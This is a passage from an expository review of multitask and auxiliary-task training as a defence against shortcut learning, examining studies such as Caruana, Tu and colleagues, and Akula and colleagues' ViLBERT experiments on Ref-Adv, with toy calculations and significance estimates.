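Caruana tested whether such a general restraint explained the benefits of joint training. In one experiment, the main task was to predict the steering direction from a simulated strip of road 32 pixels wide. Adding eight auxiliary predictions, such as the positions of the road's edges, cut the steering error by 15.9 per cent compared with the best single-task network. Caruana then shuffled the auxiliary labels among the training examples, which kept the extra outputs but broke their connection with the images. The benefit disappeared in this and his other experiments, so the gains came from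 the information in the labels. He also reported that restricting a joint network's capacity usually made it worse.

But Caruana measured accuracy on ordinary data, and restricting capacity may matter more for shortcuts. *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes* (Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues, 2023) studies a small linear model with two input features. The core feature reliably determines the label but is noisy (variance 0.6). The spurious feature is less noisy (variance 0.1) but agrees with the label in only 900 of 1,000 training examples. A classifier tends to rely on the spurious feature because it is less noisy.

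Their auxiliary task was to reconstruct both features after adding noise of variance 1. Each feature has a mean of either 1 or −1, so the best weight for reconstructing a feature with variance $\sigma^2$ is

$$w=\frac{\sigma^2+1}{\sigma^2+1+1}.$$

This comes to 0.62 for the core feature and 0.52 for the spurious one, so reconstruction favours the core feature while classification favours the spurious one. Kulkarni and colleagues then compared tight and loose limits on the size of the shared weights, measuring worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of label and spurious feature that the model handles worst.

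| Training | Tight limit | Loose limit |
|---|---|---|
| Main task only | 64.15 | 48.30 |
| Main task and reconstruction | 94.02 | 0.0 |

With the loose limit, the trunk could carry both features at full strength, so they didn't compete, and the main head relied on the spurious one. An auxiliary task that favoured the right feature was therefore not enough by itself to prevent the shortcut.

The effect was much smaller on real data. Waterbirds is a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds that usually match the type of bird. A pretrained image transformer had a worst-group accuracy of 80.1 per cent both after ordinary fine-tuning and with masked-image prediction as an auxiliary task. Its accuracy was 83.3 per cent when the auxiliary task was combined with a penalty on the size of the shared features. On a small set of online comments, the auxiliary task raised the score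 from 51.6 to 58.3 per cent without the penalty, but only to 53.7 per cent with it. Repeated runs differed by several points, so it is unclear from these comparisons how useful the penalty is.

Pretraining mattered more. Without it, the combined method scored 1.65 per cent on Waterbirds, compared with 4.5 per cent for ordinary training. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that the model couldn't learn masked-image prediction from the small dataset alone, so the task had little influence on the features. An auxiliary task can only help if the model learns it reasonably well.

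### A toy example

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the share of minority examples could decide whether an auxiliary task works. Suppose the main task has two candidate rules. The structural rule uses word order and is right on every training item. The shortcut uses only the noun and is wrong on 5 per cent of the items. Each step has a difficulty score, which stands for whatever makes a rule hard to reach in training, such as the number of updates it takes. The score is 0.20 for learning the structural feature, 0.04 for reading it from the trunk, and 0.02 for using the shortcut. Assume that training ends with the rule that has the lower sum of difficulty and training error.

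| Situation | Structural rule | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Main task alone | 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.24 | 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07 |
| Auxiliary task has put the feature in the trunk | 0.04 | 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07 |
| The same, but with no minority examples | 0.04 | 0.02 |

A model trained on the main task alone uses the shortcut. It uses the structural rule instead once an auxiliary task has made it learn the feature that the rule needs. Without minority examples in the training data, the model uses the shortcut even with the auxiliary task, because the shortcut makes no training errors and is still easier to use than the rule.

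More generally, let $\varepsilon$ be the share of minority examples, the items that contradict the shortcut. Alone, the main task ends with the structural rule only if $0.24<0.02+\varepsilon$, so minority examples must make up more than 22 per cent of the items. With the auxiliary task, this threshold falls to 2 per cent, but only if the auxiliary task teaches nearly all of the feature. If 5 per cent of the items are minority examples and more than 0.03 of the original 0.20 still counts against the main task, the shortcut still has the lower total.

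Real training doesn't add up fixed penalties, but experiments support the general idea. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed that whether a fine-tuned language model uses a feature can be predicted from how easy the feature is to extract from the pretrained model and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide for using it. They found that ease of extraction helps predict when models rely on spurious rules. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes earlier experiments by Hermann and Lampinen in which networks sometimes relied on a less predictive feature over a more predictive one because the less predictive feature had a simpler relationship to the label.

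*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) gives a proof for a case much like the one without minority examples. It analyses a two-layer network whose intended rule is "exactly one of two inputs is true", while a simpler feature is correlated with the label. The simpler feature competes with the intended rule during training and eventually suppresses it. If the correlation is as strong as possible, the simpler feature inevitably dominates. The proof covers training on one task, so it doesn't rule out that an auxiliary task could prevent this by making the intended rule even easier to use. In the toy example, that would require a reading cost below 0.02.

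The toy example's most doubtful assumption is that the main task will readily use a feature once the trunk contains it. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) reports experiments on models that had developed shared representations of cities while learning several geometric tasks. Further training then introduced a new city, Atlantis, through only some of the tasks. Models that learned about Atlantis by computing angles could use it in all the other tasks too, whereas those that learned about it by computing distances could use it only for distances. Adding some tasks to this further training even made the models perform worse than training on the best single task. One explanation in the paper is that training on such tasks may bypass the shared representations and store the new information elsewhere in the network.

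### A test with sentence pairs

The clearest test of the role of minority examples comes from text. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model pretrained on about ten times as much text. They used two main tasks, both with a shortcut based on shared words:

- In natural language inference, the model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first. In MNLI, a training set of 393,000 pairs, it usually does if the two share most of their words. The HANS test set includes pairs where that fails. For instance, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" doesn't imply "The manager saw the tourists".
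- In paraphrase identification, the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. Quora Question Pairs (QQP) has 364,000 training pairs, and those with identical words, such as "Bangkok vs Shanghai?" and "Shanghai vs Bangkok?", are usually paraphrases. PAWS-QQP has 677 test pairs, many of which have the same words in a different order and a different meaning.

Tu and colleagues counted 727 minority examples in the MNLI training set and 247 in the QQP training set, or about 0.2 and 0.07 per cent of the pairs. Removing such examples from MNLI sharply lowered the HANS scores of ordinary fine-tuned models, while removing the same number of random examples didn't.

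For joint training, they gave each dataset its own output layer and sampled it in proportion to its size. The auxiliary data for MNLI were SNLI (another inference dataset), QQP, and PAWS pairs. For QQP they were MNLI, SNLI and HANS. The scores are averages over five random seeds:

| Model | Training | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS-QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Single task | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
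| BERT | Joint | 83.7 | 68.2 | 91.3 | 45.9 |
| RoBERTa | Single task | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa | Joint | 86.4 | 72.8 | 91.7 | 51.7 |

Joint training raised BERT's score on both shifted tests, but it helped RoBERTa only on PAWS-QQP. Tu and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa already generalises well from the minority examples in MNLI, so the auxiliary data adds little. On the paraphrase task, the gap between ordinary and shifted data narrowed without any loss on ordinary data, though BERT's 45.9 per cent on the shifted data was still worse than random guessing. On MNLI, both models lost about a point on ordinary data.

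BERT's gain on HANS is less certain than its gain on PAWS-QQP. The paper gives the standard deviation of the single-task score as 3.4 points in one table and 0.2 in another. With the larger figure, the gain would still be unlikely to arise by chance ($p$ of about 0.01), but it would miss the paper's threshold of 0.001. The gain is also smaller than those from other changes. BERT had scored 53.8 per cent on HANS in earlier work, and Tu and colleagues got 62.5 with longer fine-tuning and no auxiliary task. A larger version of BERT reached 71.4.

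To find out where the improvement on PAWS-QQP came from, they removed 228 minority examples from QQP and repeated the joint training. BERT's score fell from 45.9 to 38.2 per cent, close to the 36.1 it had reached without any auxiliary data. Removing 228 random QQP pairs instead left it at 44.3. Removing the 727 minority examples from MNLI, an auxiliary dataset, also left it at 44.3, about the same as removing random MNLI pairs (45.0). So the auxiliary data helped mainly by enabling BERT to learn more from the few minority examples in QQP.

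HANS shows the same pattern. About 85 per cent of the minority examples in MNLI resemble one of HANS's three categories, in which the second sentence reuses words from the first in any order. BERT's score on that category rose from 75.8 to 89.5 per cent. On the other two, it rose only from 59.1 to 61.9 per cent and from 52.7 to 53.1 per cent.

Tu and colleagues therefore conclude that joint training doesn't enable a model to extrapolate to patterns missing from its main training data. Including HANS, which tests for the shortcut, in the auxiliary data made little difference. When they left it out of the auxiliary data for QQP, the PAWS-QQP score fell by only 0.6 points, compared with 3.6 points when they left out MNLI.

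The comparison lacks a result for single-task training without the 228 minority examples. The 38.2 per cent comes from joint training without them, and the 36.1 per cent from single-task training with them. If single-task training without them scored well below 36.1 per cent, joint training would have some benefit that doesn't depend on minority examples. The drop of 7.7 points still shows that most of the measured gain depends on them.

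RefCOCOg probably has more minority examples than QQP. About 16 per cent of its test phrases depend on word order for their meaning, and if the same holds for the training set, about 13,000 training phrases do too. The noun shortcut will still pick the right object for many of these, but if it fails on even a small fraction, those failures would be minority examples that an auxiliary task could help the model learn from.

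If minority examples matter this much, using them directly should work better than adding other tasks. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, first train a small model and treat the examples it gets wrong as minority examples. When they train the main model, they mix the representation of a majority example with that of a minority example that has the same label. This raised BERT's accuracy on shifted inference data from 62.4 to 75.6 per cent, and on shifted paraphrase data from 33.8 to 56.9, while ordinary accuracy fell by less than half a point. These gains are more than twice those from joint training in Tu and colleagues' experiments, although the two studies trained their models somewhat differently.

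### When the second task brings its own shortcut

Joint training can also make a model rely more on shortcuts. *Think Twice* (2023) compared two language models trained on many tasks, Flan-T5 and T0, with models fine-tuned on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset with known shortcuts. Flan-T5 relied on the shortcuts hardly more than people do, but T0 relied on them more than the models fine-tuned on SQuAD.

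Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation*, argue that a second task can make a shortcut available. Suppose a model learns to recognise cows and also to classify scenes. The background is a legitimate feature for classifying scenes, so the trunk has to encode it. If most cows in the training data stand in pastures, the cow head can use the background too, even though it is spurious for recognising cows, and will fail when the cows are elsewhere.

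They prove this for two tasks with labels $Y_a$ and $Y_b$, each 1 or −1, which agree with probability $m$. A small calculation shows why. Let the feature for each task, $F_a$ or $F_b$, be normally distributed around its label with variance $\sigma^2$, and let both labels be equally likely. The log-odds that $Y_a=1$ are then

$$\frac{2F_a}{\sigma^2}+\log\frac{m\,e^{s}+(1-m)\,e^{-s}}{(1-m)\,e^{s}+m\,e^{-s}},\qquad s=\frac{F_b}{\sigma^2}.$$

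The second term vanishes if $m=0.5$. Otherwise the most accurate classifier for the training distribution uses the other task's feature. If $m=0.9$ and the animal is too blurred to identify ($F_a=0$), an obvious pasture makes a cow 90 per cent likely, so "cow" is a good guess as long as the correlation holds. Even at $m=0.5$, chance correlations in a limited training set will give the irrelevant feature some weight.

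This calculation applies to any classifier that has access to both features, and a model trained only on cows could also learn about pastures. The scene task matters because it puts the background in the trunk, where the cow head only has to read it. In the toy example, suppose a background feature carries a penalty of 0.20 for learning it and 0.02 for reading it, and gives the wrong main-task answer on 1 per cent of training items. Its total is 0.23 when the main task is trained alone, much higher than the noun shortcut's. If an auxiliary task has already put the background in the trunk, the total falls to 0.03, lower than even the structural rule's 0.04.

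Hu and colleagues tested the idea on two artificial datasets in which they knew which features each task should use. In one of them, Multi-MNIST, each image contains two handwritten digits, and each task is to recognise one of them. The correlation between the two labels changed after training. To measure reliance on spurious features, they used gradients to compute what share of the classifier's sensitivity to its input fell on the other task's features.

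| Dataset | Training | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Spurious share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-SEM | Single task | 93.1% | 90.6% | 12.8% |
| Multi-SEM | Joint | 93.6% | 88.2% | 24.6% |
| Multi-MNIST | Single task | 98.1% | 87.4% | 26.1% |
| Multi-MNIST | Joint | 98.7% | 84.6% | 32.8% |

The jointly trained models did worse on held-out data and relied more on the wrong features. They fitted the training data slightly better, however, so the worse held-out results don't come from difficulty in optimising two tasks at once.

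A recommender system can develop the same problem. *ORCA* (2025) examines a model that predicts whether people will click on an item and how long they will then spend on it. The model used its click signal as a shortcut for predicting time spent, so it became poor at recognising items that hold people's attention for a moderate time.

Hu and colleagues' remedy, MT-CRL, replaces the single trunk with several modules $\Phi_1,\dots,\Phi_K$ and learns which modules each task should use. The prediction for task $t$ is

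$$\hat Y_t=f_t\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{K}A_{t,i}\,\Phi_i(X)\Big),\qquad 0\le A_{t,i}\le 1,$$

where $f_t$ is the task's head and $A_{t,i}$ is its weight on module $i$. One penalty discourages the modules from producing correlated outputs, so that the background and the animal can end up in separate modules. Others encourage each task to use few modules while keeping all the modules in use. A further penalty applies when the gradient for a weight differs between the training and validation data. A module that helps the cow task in one set but not in the other should then lose influence on that task.

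On five datasets, MT-CRL achieved an average relative improvement of 5.5 per cent over plain joint training, or 3.0 per cent without the last penalty. In a test on film data, the plain model had a module that responded to title words such as "strip" and "die". This module influenced predictions about children's films but made them worse on the validation set. With MT-CRL, the module for children's films responded to words such as "Alice" and "Jungle". The method needs validation data in which the misleading correlation has changed, which a developer may not have.

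Joint training doesn't always do harm. In the same experiments, plain joint training did better than single-task training on three of the five datasets, by as much as 12 per cent on NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes. Choosing which tasks to train together also helps. *Identification of Negative Transfers in Multitask Learning Using Surrogate Models* (2023) used an algorithm to make that choice, and worst-group accuracy was on average 1.17 per cent higher than with single-task methods, including some designed to raise it.

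Changing the weight $\lambda$ on the auxiliary loss may not be enough to remove a spurious feature. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-MTL*, study a simplified model in which the trunk mixes stable features with nuisance features such as lighting. An angle $\psi$ measures the mixing, and a distribution shift changes the covariance of the nuisance features from $\Sigma^S$ to $\Sigma^T$. They prove that for any method that only reweights the tasks' gradients, there is some task and some shift for which the error rises by at least

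$$c\,\sin^2(\psi)\,\lVert\Sigma^T-\Sigma^S\rVert_F ,$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. The result is a worst case for a trunk that remains mixed. It doesn't say how large $\psi$ will be after training, and a well-chosen auxiliary task might reduce it.

Wu and colleagues' remedy splits the trunk's output into two parts and lets the task heads use only one. The other part is meant to absorb nuisance features, and the model also trains on reconstructed images in which those features have been swapped. This method did better than ten others on both ordinary and shifted image data. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) also splits the representation, but it uses the auxiliary task to predict the confounding feature, so that information about that feature goes into a separate part.

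Splitting features suits the cow example better than the pastry example. A cow classifier can ignore the background, but a model needs the word "pastry" to interpret "the blue fork next to the pastry". The shortcut in the pastry example uses a relevant word in the wrong way, so the auxiliary task has to teach the model how the words relate to each other.

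## Did training ViLBERT on relational questions make it more robust?

When Akula and colleagues trained ViLBERT on GQA questions alongside RefCOCOg, its accuracy on Ref-Adv rose from 70.90 to 73.92 per cent, and it did slightly better on the ordinary test set. This experiment, from the 2020 paper that introduced Ref-Adv, is the most direct test of whether a second task can weaken the word-order shortcut. The gain is probably too large to come from the choice of test phrases alone. But Akula and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, and their control experiments only partly support the idea that the relational questions caused the gain.

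### Relational questions as the second task

Akula and colleagues used GQA questions that require reasoning about sentence structure and spatial relations, a set they call GQA-Rel. It would include "Is the boy in a red hat standing next to a yellow bus?" but not "Is the boy wearing a hat?" The set has 1.42 million questions, nearly 18 for every RefCOCOg training phrase.

The two tasks share ViLBERT's transformer and co-attention layers, but each has its own head. Training alternates between batches of phrases and batches of questions, as Luong and colleagues had proposed. Each task's influence on the shared layers depends on how often it gets a batch and on its learning rate, which scales each update.

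GQA-Rel may do less to teach the model word order than its name suggests. "Is the bag to the right of the door?" and "Is the door to the right of the bag?" have different answers, so a model needs word order to answer them. But a question about a man holding an umbrella has only one sensible reading, whatever the order. Akula and colleagues measured how many RefCOCOg phrases people can understand with the words shuffled, but didn't do the same for the GQA questions.

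### The results

The table compares ordinary ViLBERT with the jointly trained model. The last two columns give the gain's approximate standard error and the gain divided by that error.

| Test set | Phrases | ViLBERT | With GQA-Rel | Gain | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full test set | 9,602 | 83.63 | 84.30 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 1.3 |
| Ref-Easy | 8,034 | 85.93 | 86.23 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
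| Ref-Hard | 1,568 | 72.00 | 73.79 | 1.79 | 1.59 | 1.1 |
| Ref-Adv | 3,704 | 70.90 | 73.92 | 3.02 | 1.04 | 2.9 |

(The jointly trained model's scores on Ref-Easy and Ref-Hard imply 84.20 per cent on the full test set rather than 84.30, a discrepancy of about ten phrases.)

The jointly trained model got about 24 more phrases right than ordinary ViLBERT on Ref-Easy, 28 more on Ref-Hard and 112 more on Ref-Adv, which reduced errors by 2, 6 and 10 per cent respectively. The gains were largest on Ref-Adv, where word order matters most, which is consistent with the model having learned to use word order more often. Better object recognition alone would probably have reduced errors more evenly across the three sets.

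The gap between Ref-Easy and Ref-Adv fell from 15.0 to 12.3 points, and neither score went down. A defence against shortcuts should produce this pattern, though the change is modest. If, as assumed earlier, ViLBERT either uses word order correctly or guesses between two objects, then it went from using word order on about 42 per cent of Ref-Adv phrases to about 48 per cent. People scored 96 per cent on a sample of these phrases, so joint training closed about an eighth of the distance to human performance.

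Training on both tasks improved performance on each. ViLBERT scored 53.7 per cent on GQA-Rel when trained on it alone and 56.0 per cent when trained on both tasks. Training the trunk on referring expressions therefore seems to have helped with the questions too, even though there were far fewer expressions than questions. Still, the jointly trained model got 44 per cent of the questions wrong, so it learned the auxiliary task only in part, which may limit how much that task helps with referring expressions.

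### Did the model generalise to a new distribution?

The jointly trained model scores almost the same on Ref-Hard (73.79 per cent) and Ref-Adv (73.92 per cent), which Akula and colleagues take as a sign that it generalises to an unseen distribution.

Ordinary ViLBERT scored 1.1 points higher on Ref-Hard than on Ref-Adv, a difference of less than one standard error for sets of this size. After joint training, it scored 0.1 points higher on Ref-Adv. The standard error of this 1.2-point change is about 1.9 points, so there is little evidence that joint training helped more with the rewritten phrases than with the hard phrases in the original data.

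The jointly trained model also gets about a quarter of the phrases wrong in both sets, so its similar scores don't show that it handles either set well. It still does 12.4 points worse on Ref-Hard than on Ref-Easy, which Akula and colleagues describe as room for improvement. Better evidence is that the gap between Ref-Easy and Ref-Adv shrank by 2.7 points, or about 2.3 standard errors.

### How much could be chance?

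The standard errors treat each test phrase as an independent draw and the two models' results as unrelated. For accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ on $n$ phrases, the standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}} .$$

For Ref-Adv this gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.709\times 0.291+0.739\times 0.261}{3704}}\approx 0.0104,$$

or 1.04 points. A gain of 2.9 standard errors would arise by chance about four times in a thousand if the two models were equally good. Akula and colleagues tried six alternatives to ordinary ViLBERT in all, so a gain this large somewhere among them is less surprising. Multiplying the probability by six, a cautious correction, gives about 2 per cent.

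Neither assumption is quite right. Both models answered the same phrases and probably fail on many of the same ones, so the comparison is more precise than the formula implies. If exactly one model is right on a share $d$ of the phrases and the gain is $g$, the standard error is $\sqrt{(d-g^2)/n}$. If $d$ were 0.2, the gain would be 4.1 standard errors on Ref-Adv and 1.6 on Ref-Hard. The overall scores are not enough to calculate the real value of $d$.

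On the other hand, the 3,704 phrases in Ref-Adv describe only 976 images, nearly four phrases per image, and a model that misjudges an image may get several of its phrases wrong. If results on the same image have a correlation of 0.2, the standard error grows by a quarter and the gain falls from 2.9 to 2.3 standard errors. The two corrections work in opposite directions, so 2.9 standard errors is a reasonable rough figure for the gain when the only uncertainty counted is from the choice of phrases.

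Training adds a separate source of uncertainty. The head's starting values and the order of the examples are random, so training the same model twice gives different scores. *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* (2020) fine-tuned five vision-language transformers ten times each on two tasks, one of which was RefCOCO+, a dataset closely related to RefCOCOg. A model's best and worst runs often differed by a point or more. *Learning More May Not Be Better* (2022) found gaps of more than one point between the best and worst of ten runs on nine vision-language tasks. The largest gap was 2.44 points, on an image retrieval task where the scores had a standard deviation of 0.87. The researchers then ran each of their main experiments three times because they considered single runs unreliable.

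Ten runs usually span about three standard deviations, so a spread of one point corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.3. Variation of that size would barely affect the result, leaving the gain on Ref-Adv at about 2.6 standard errors, whereas a standard deviation of 0.87 would reduce it to 1.9.

However, these figures come from ordinary test sets, and scores on shifted data may vary more. For BERT on HANS, one of the two standard deviations in Tu and colleagues' paper is 3.4 points. If ViLBERT's score on Ref-Adv varied that much, a single gain of three points would be very weak evidence of greater robustness.

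### Was it the relational questions that helped?

To check whether the gain came merely from the extra data, Akula and colleagues replaced GQA-Rel with the standard VQA dataset. They also tried transfer learning with each of the two datasets. Ordinary ViLBERT, with neither dataset, scored 70.90 per cent on Ref-Adv. The other scores were:

| Question dataset | Trained jointly with RefCOCOg | Trained before RefCOCOg |
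|---|---|---|
| VQA | 70.82 | 72.96 |
| GQA-Rel | 73.92 | 70.78 |

The joint training results support the choice of relational questions. Training with VQA also adds many questions about photographs, but it left the Ref-Adv score almost unchanged. Training with GQA-Rel did 3.1 points better, or about three standard errors. Simply adding more data, or a second task that limits what the trunk can memorise, therefore doesn't seem to be enough to improve robustness.

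VQA is an imperfect control because it is smaller than GQA-Rel, its questions come from people rather than a program, and it uses a different collection of photographs. Both question datasets also share some images with RefCOCOg, which could affect the scores. A closer comparison would use an equal number of GQA questions that don't involve relations. Another would keep GQA-Rel but shuffle the words in each question. If the gain on Ref-Adv remained after shuffling, it couldn't be due to the model learning word order from the questions.

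Transfer learning, by contrast, didn't help at all. ViLBERT trained on GQA-Rel first, but it may have forgotten the relational features during the final stage, when only the RefCOCOg loss was active.

But training on VQA first raised the score by 2.1 points, about two standard errors, even though the model had the same opportunity to forget. This score is less than one point below the score from joint training with GQA-Rel, a difference that could easily be chance. So an ordinary question-answering dataset did nearly as well as the relational one when the model was trained on it first. Perhaps VQA teaches ViLBERT something more durable, such as better links between words and objects, but joint training on the same questions would presumably teach that too.

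Weller and colleagues' rule about dataset size doesn't explain the pattern either. RefCOCOg is smaller than both question datasets, so the rule predicts that joint training would be better with both. It was 3.1 points better with GQA-Rel but 2.1 points worse with VQA.

The choice of test phrases is unlikely to explain this reversal, because the advantage of joint over sequential training is 5.3 points greater with GQA-Rel than with VQA, a difference of about 3.6 standard errors. Either a dataset's effect depends on when the model sees it, or training runs differ a lot by chance. The five scores, including ordinary ViLBERT's, have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Five runs of a single model would typically be spread out about as much if the standard deviation between runs were about 1.3 points on Ref-Adv.

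That is more variation than the studies of repeated runs found on ordinary test sets, but it isn't implausible for shifted data. Training each version five times would show whether the reversal is real. For now, the results give some support to using relational questions as an auxiliary task, and much weaker support to the broader claim that joint training is better than sequential training for robustness.

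### Training against mismatched pairs

Akula and colleagues also tried to make ViLBERT more sensitive to language without a second task. Their contrastive method penalises the model when it handles a mismatched example almost as well as a correct one.

Let $\ell(i,e,b)$ be ViLBERT's ordinary loss for an image $i$, an expression $e$ and the correct box $b$. For each training example, the method takes another example $(i',e',b')$ from the same batch and makes two mismatches. One combines the original image and box with the wrong expression, and the other combines the original expression with the wrong image and box. The added loss has the form

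$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{con}}=F\big[\tau+\ell(i,e,b)-\ell(i,e',b)\big]_+ + F\big[\tau+\ell(i,e,b)-\ell(i',e,b')\big]_+ ,$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. The penalty disappears once the loss on the correct example is lower than the loss on the mismatch by at least the margin $\tau$. $F$ combines the penalties from the other examples in the batch. It either adds them up or keeps only the largest, so that the model concentrates on the mismatch it finds most convincing.

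For example, with a margin of 0.5, a correct example with a loss of 0.3 and a mismatch with a loss of 0.6 would give a penalty of 0.2. If the mismatch had a loss of 2 instead, there would be no penalty.

Adding up the penalties raised accuracy on Ref-Adv from 70.90 to 72.30 per cent, and keeping only the largest raised it to 73.35. Both versions slightly lowered accuracy on the full test set. Akula and colleagues suggest that the model stopped relying on some biases that the training and test sets share. If so, the small drop would be acceptable, since the model would be using fewer shortcuts.

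It is unclear why this loss should teach word order, because the wrong expression belongs to another photograph and usually mentions different objects, so the model can often detect the mismatch from the nouns alone. Keeping only the largest penalty may help by picking out the rare cases where the wrong expression is a close match. A pair of expressions with the same nouns in a different arrangement, such as "a purse hanging from a chair" and "a chair with a purse hanging from it", would test word order more directly, but a random batch will hardly ever contain one.

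On Ref-Adv, the better contrastive version scores only 0.6 points below joint training with GQA-Rel, a difference well within sampling error. Joint training has the advantage of also preserving ViLBERT's accuracy on ordinary data, but the contrastive method needs no second dataset.

### Later work by the same group

Nobody seems to have repeated the joint training on these test sets. In two 2021 papers, Akula and others switched to artificial images of coloured shapes and changed the architecture instead of adding a task. Both papers use neural module networks, which break an expression into steps, such as finding the cubes and then keeping the small ones, and assemble a network with a module for each step.

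In *Mind the Context* (Akula, Gella and colleagues, 2021), each module also receives the relevant surrounding words. This raised accuracy by 8.1 points over the best earlier module network on expressions that refer to a single object, and by as much as 10.4 points over other models on a new test set of altered expressions.

*Robust Visual Reasoning via Language Guided Neural Module Networks* (Akula, Jampani and colleagues, 2021) presents a model in which the referring expression changes how each module processes the image. On CLEVR-Ref+, which contains nearly 0.8 million expressions about coloured shapes, this model scored 84.3 per cent and ViLBERT scored 68.7. On the expressions that refer to a single object, the scores were 63.3 and 44.3.

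They also wrote 1,412 test expressions called C3-Ref+. Some combine familiar phrases in new ways. Others are existing expressions altered so that the target changes, much like the phrases in Ref-Adv. Earlier models lost up to 18 points on this set, while their own model lost less than five. Its results are averages over five runs, unlike those of the 2020 experiment.

The same paper shows how poorly ViLBERT can cope with new combinations of familiar words. After training on CLEVR, a set of questions about coloured shapes, it answered 93.0 per cent of ordinary test questions correctly, but only 51.2 per cent of those from CLOSURE, which tests such combinations. The suggested reason for ViLBERT's weak results is that these images differ from the web photographs used in its pretraining. That may explain its low scores on CLEVR-Ref+, but it can't easily explain the 42-point drop on CLOSURE, because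 ViLBERT did well on ordinary CLEVR questions about the same kind of image.

These results leave open whether GQA-Rel would have helped on the artificial images, because neither paper tested ViLBERT with a second task.

### Newer models on Ref-Adv

Other researchers still use Ref-Adv to test new systems. *NAVER* (2025) compares several on both RefCOCOg and Ref-Adv, and Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026) add *VIRO*, which uses no RefCOCOg training data. In VIRO, a language model translates each phrase into a short program, which finds objects and checks the relations between them one step at a time.

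| Model | Trained on RefCOCOg | RefCOCOg test | Ref-Adv | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT | Yes | 83.6 | 70.9 | 12.7 |
| ViLBERT with GQA-Rel | Yes | 84.3 | 73.9 | 10.4 |
| SimVG | Yes | 88.9 | 74.4 | 14.5 |
| Florence2-L | Yes | 90.9 | 71.8 | 19.1 |
| Grounding DINO-B | Yes | 80.3 | 78.0 | 2.3 |
| Grounding DINO-T | No | 60.6 | 60.5 | 0.1 |
| GLIP-L | No | 54.6 | 55.7 | −1.1 |
| VIRO | No | 66.3 | 63.8 | 2.5 |

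ViLBERT chose among annotated boxes, whereas the newer systems had to find the objects themselves, so the drops from the ordinary test to Ref-Adv are more comparable than the scores. Florence2-L scores 7 points higher than ViLBERT on the ordinary test but only about one point higher on Ref-Adv, so its drop is larger. SimVG's drop is also larger than ViLBERT's. Florence2-L's developers trained it on many vision tasks, so training on several tasks doesn't by itself remove the drop.

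Some systems that had never trained on RefCOCOg lost almost no accuracy on Ref-Adv. This suggests that Ref-Adv isn't much harder in itself, and that other models' larger drops come from regularities they learned from RefCOCOg. But the untrained systems are also much less accurate on ordinary phrases, so their accuracy has less room to fall. Some may be making little use of word order on either test. Three other systems tested in *NAVER*, which translate phrases into programs or logical rules, also had no RefCOCOg training but lost more, between 4 and 9 points.

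Grounding DINO-B looks like an exception because it was trained on RefCOCOg and lost only 2.3 points. However, *NePTune* (Kamali and Kordjamshidi, 2025) reports its accuracy on Ref-Adv as 60.85 per cent instead of 78.0. The lower figure is close to the score of the smaller Grounding DINO-T, so the two papers may have tested different versions of the model.

Kamali and Kordjamshidi also tested general vision-language models on Ref-Adv. InternVL2.5-8B scored 76.13 per cent and Qwen2VL-7B scored 81.07, about ten points more than ordinary ViLBERT but well below people. They then had each model judge simple statements, such as whether one marked object is to the left of another, and used a program to combine the answers according to the structure of the phrase. Together with a final check of the chosen object, this method raised InternVL2.5's score by 2.0 points but lowered Qwen2VL's by 0.1. If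 a failure to use sentence structure were the main cause of Qwen2VL's remaining errors, the program should have helped more, although mistakes in the simple judgements could have cancelled out some of the benefit.

A high score on Ref-Adv may also be weak evidence of robustness to other kinds of shift. On Ref-GTA, which uses images from a video game, InternVL2.5-8B found the right object for 7.0 per cent of the phrases, and Qwen2VL-7B for 1.8 per cent. When the program used the same models only for the simple judgements, accuracy rose to about 69 per cent with both. The models could evidently recognise much of what was in the images, but they couldn't reliably turn a whole phrase into the right box.

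## Does training on many tasks at once help more?

Joint training with one relational dataset raised ViLBERT's accuracy on Ref-Adv by three points. Lu, Goswami and colleagues (2019), in *12-in-1*, trained one ViLBERT on twelve datasets, and on average it scored two points higher than twelve separate models. However, they wanted one model for many uses, not a defence against shortcuts, and they tested it only on ordinary data. Later tests with altered captions and shifted data gave mixed results. The twelve-dataset model is far better than a ViLBERT trained only on web captions at telling whether an object is present, but worse at telling who is doing what to whom.

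### How one model learns twelve datasets

The datasets fall into four groups:

- Three are VQA datasets: the second version of VQA, GQA, and the Visual Genome questions.
- Two are for image retrieval, in which the model finds the image that matches a caption. They are COCO, a large collection of photographs with captions written by people, and the smaller Flickr30k.
- Five require the model to pick out a region of an image. RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg use phrases, Visual7W uses questions, and GuessWhat uses dialogues.
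- Two are for verification. In NLVR2, the model decides whether a statement is true of a pair of images. In SNLI-VE, it decides whether an image confirms a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open.

All twelve datasets share ViLBERT's trunk, and similar datasets also share a head, so the joint model has six heads. It has 270 million parameters, compared with about 3 billion in total for twelve separate models.

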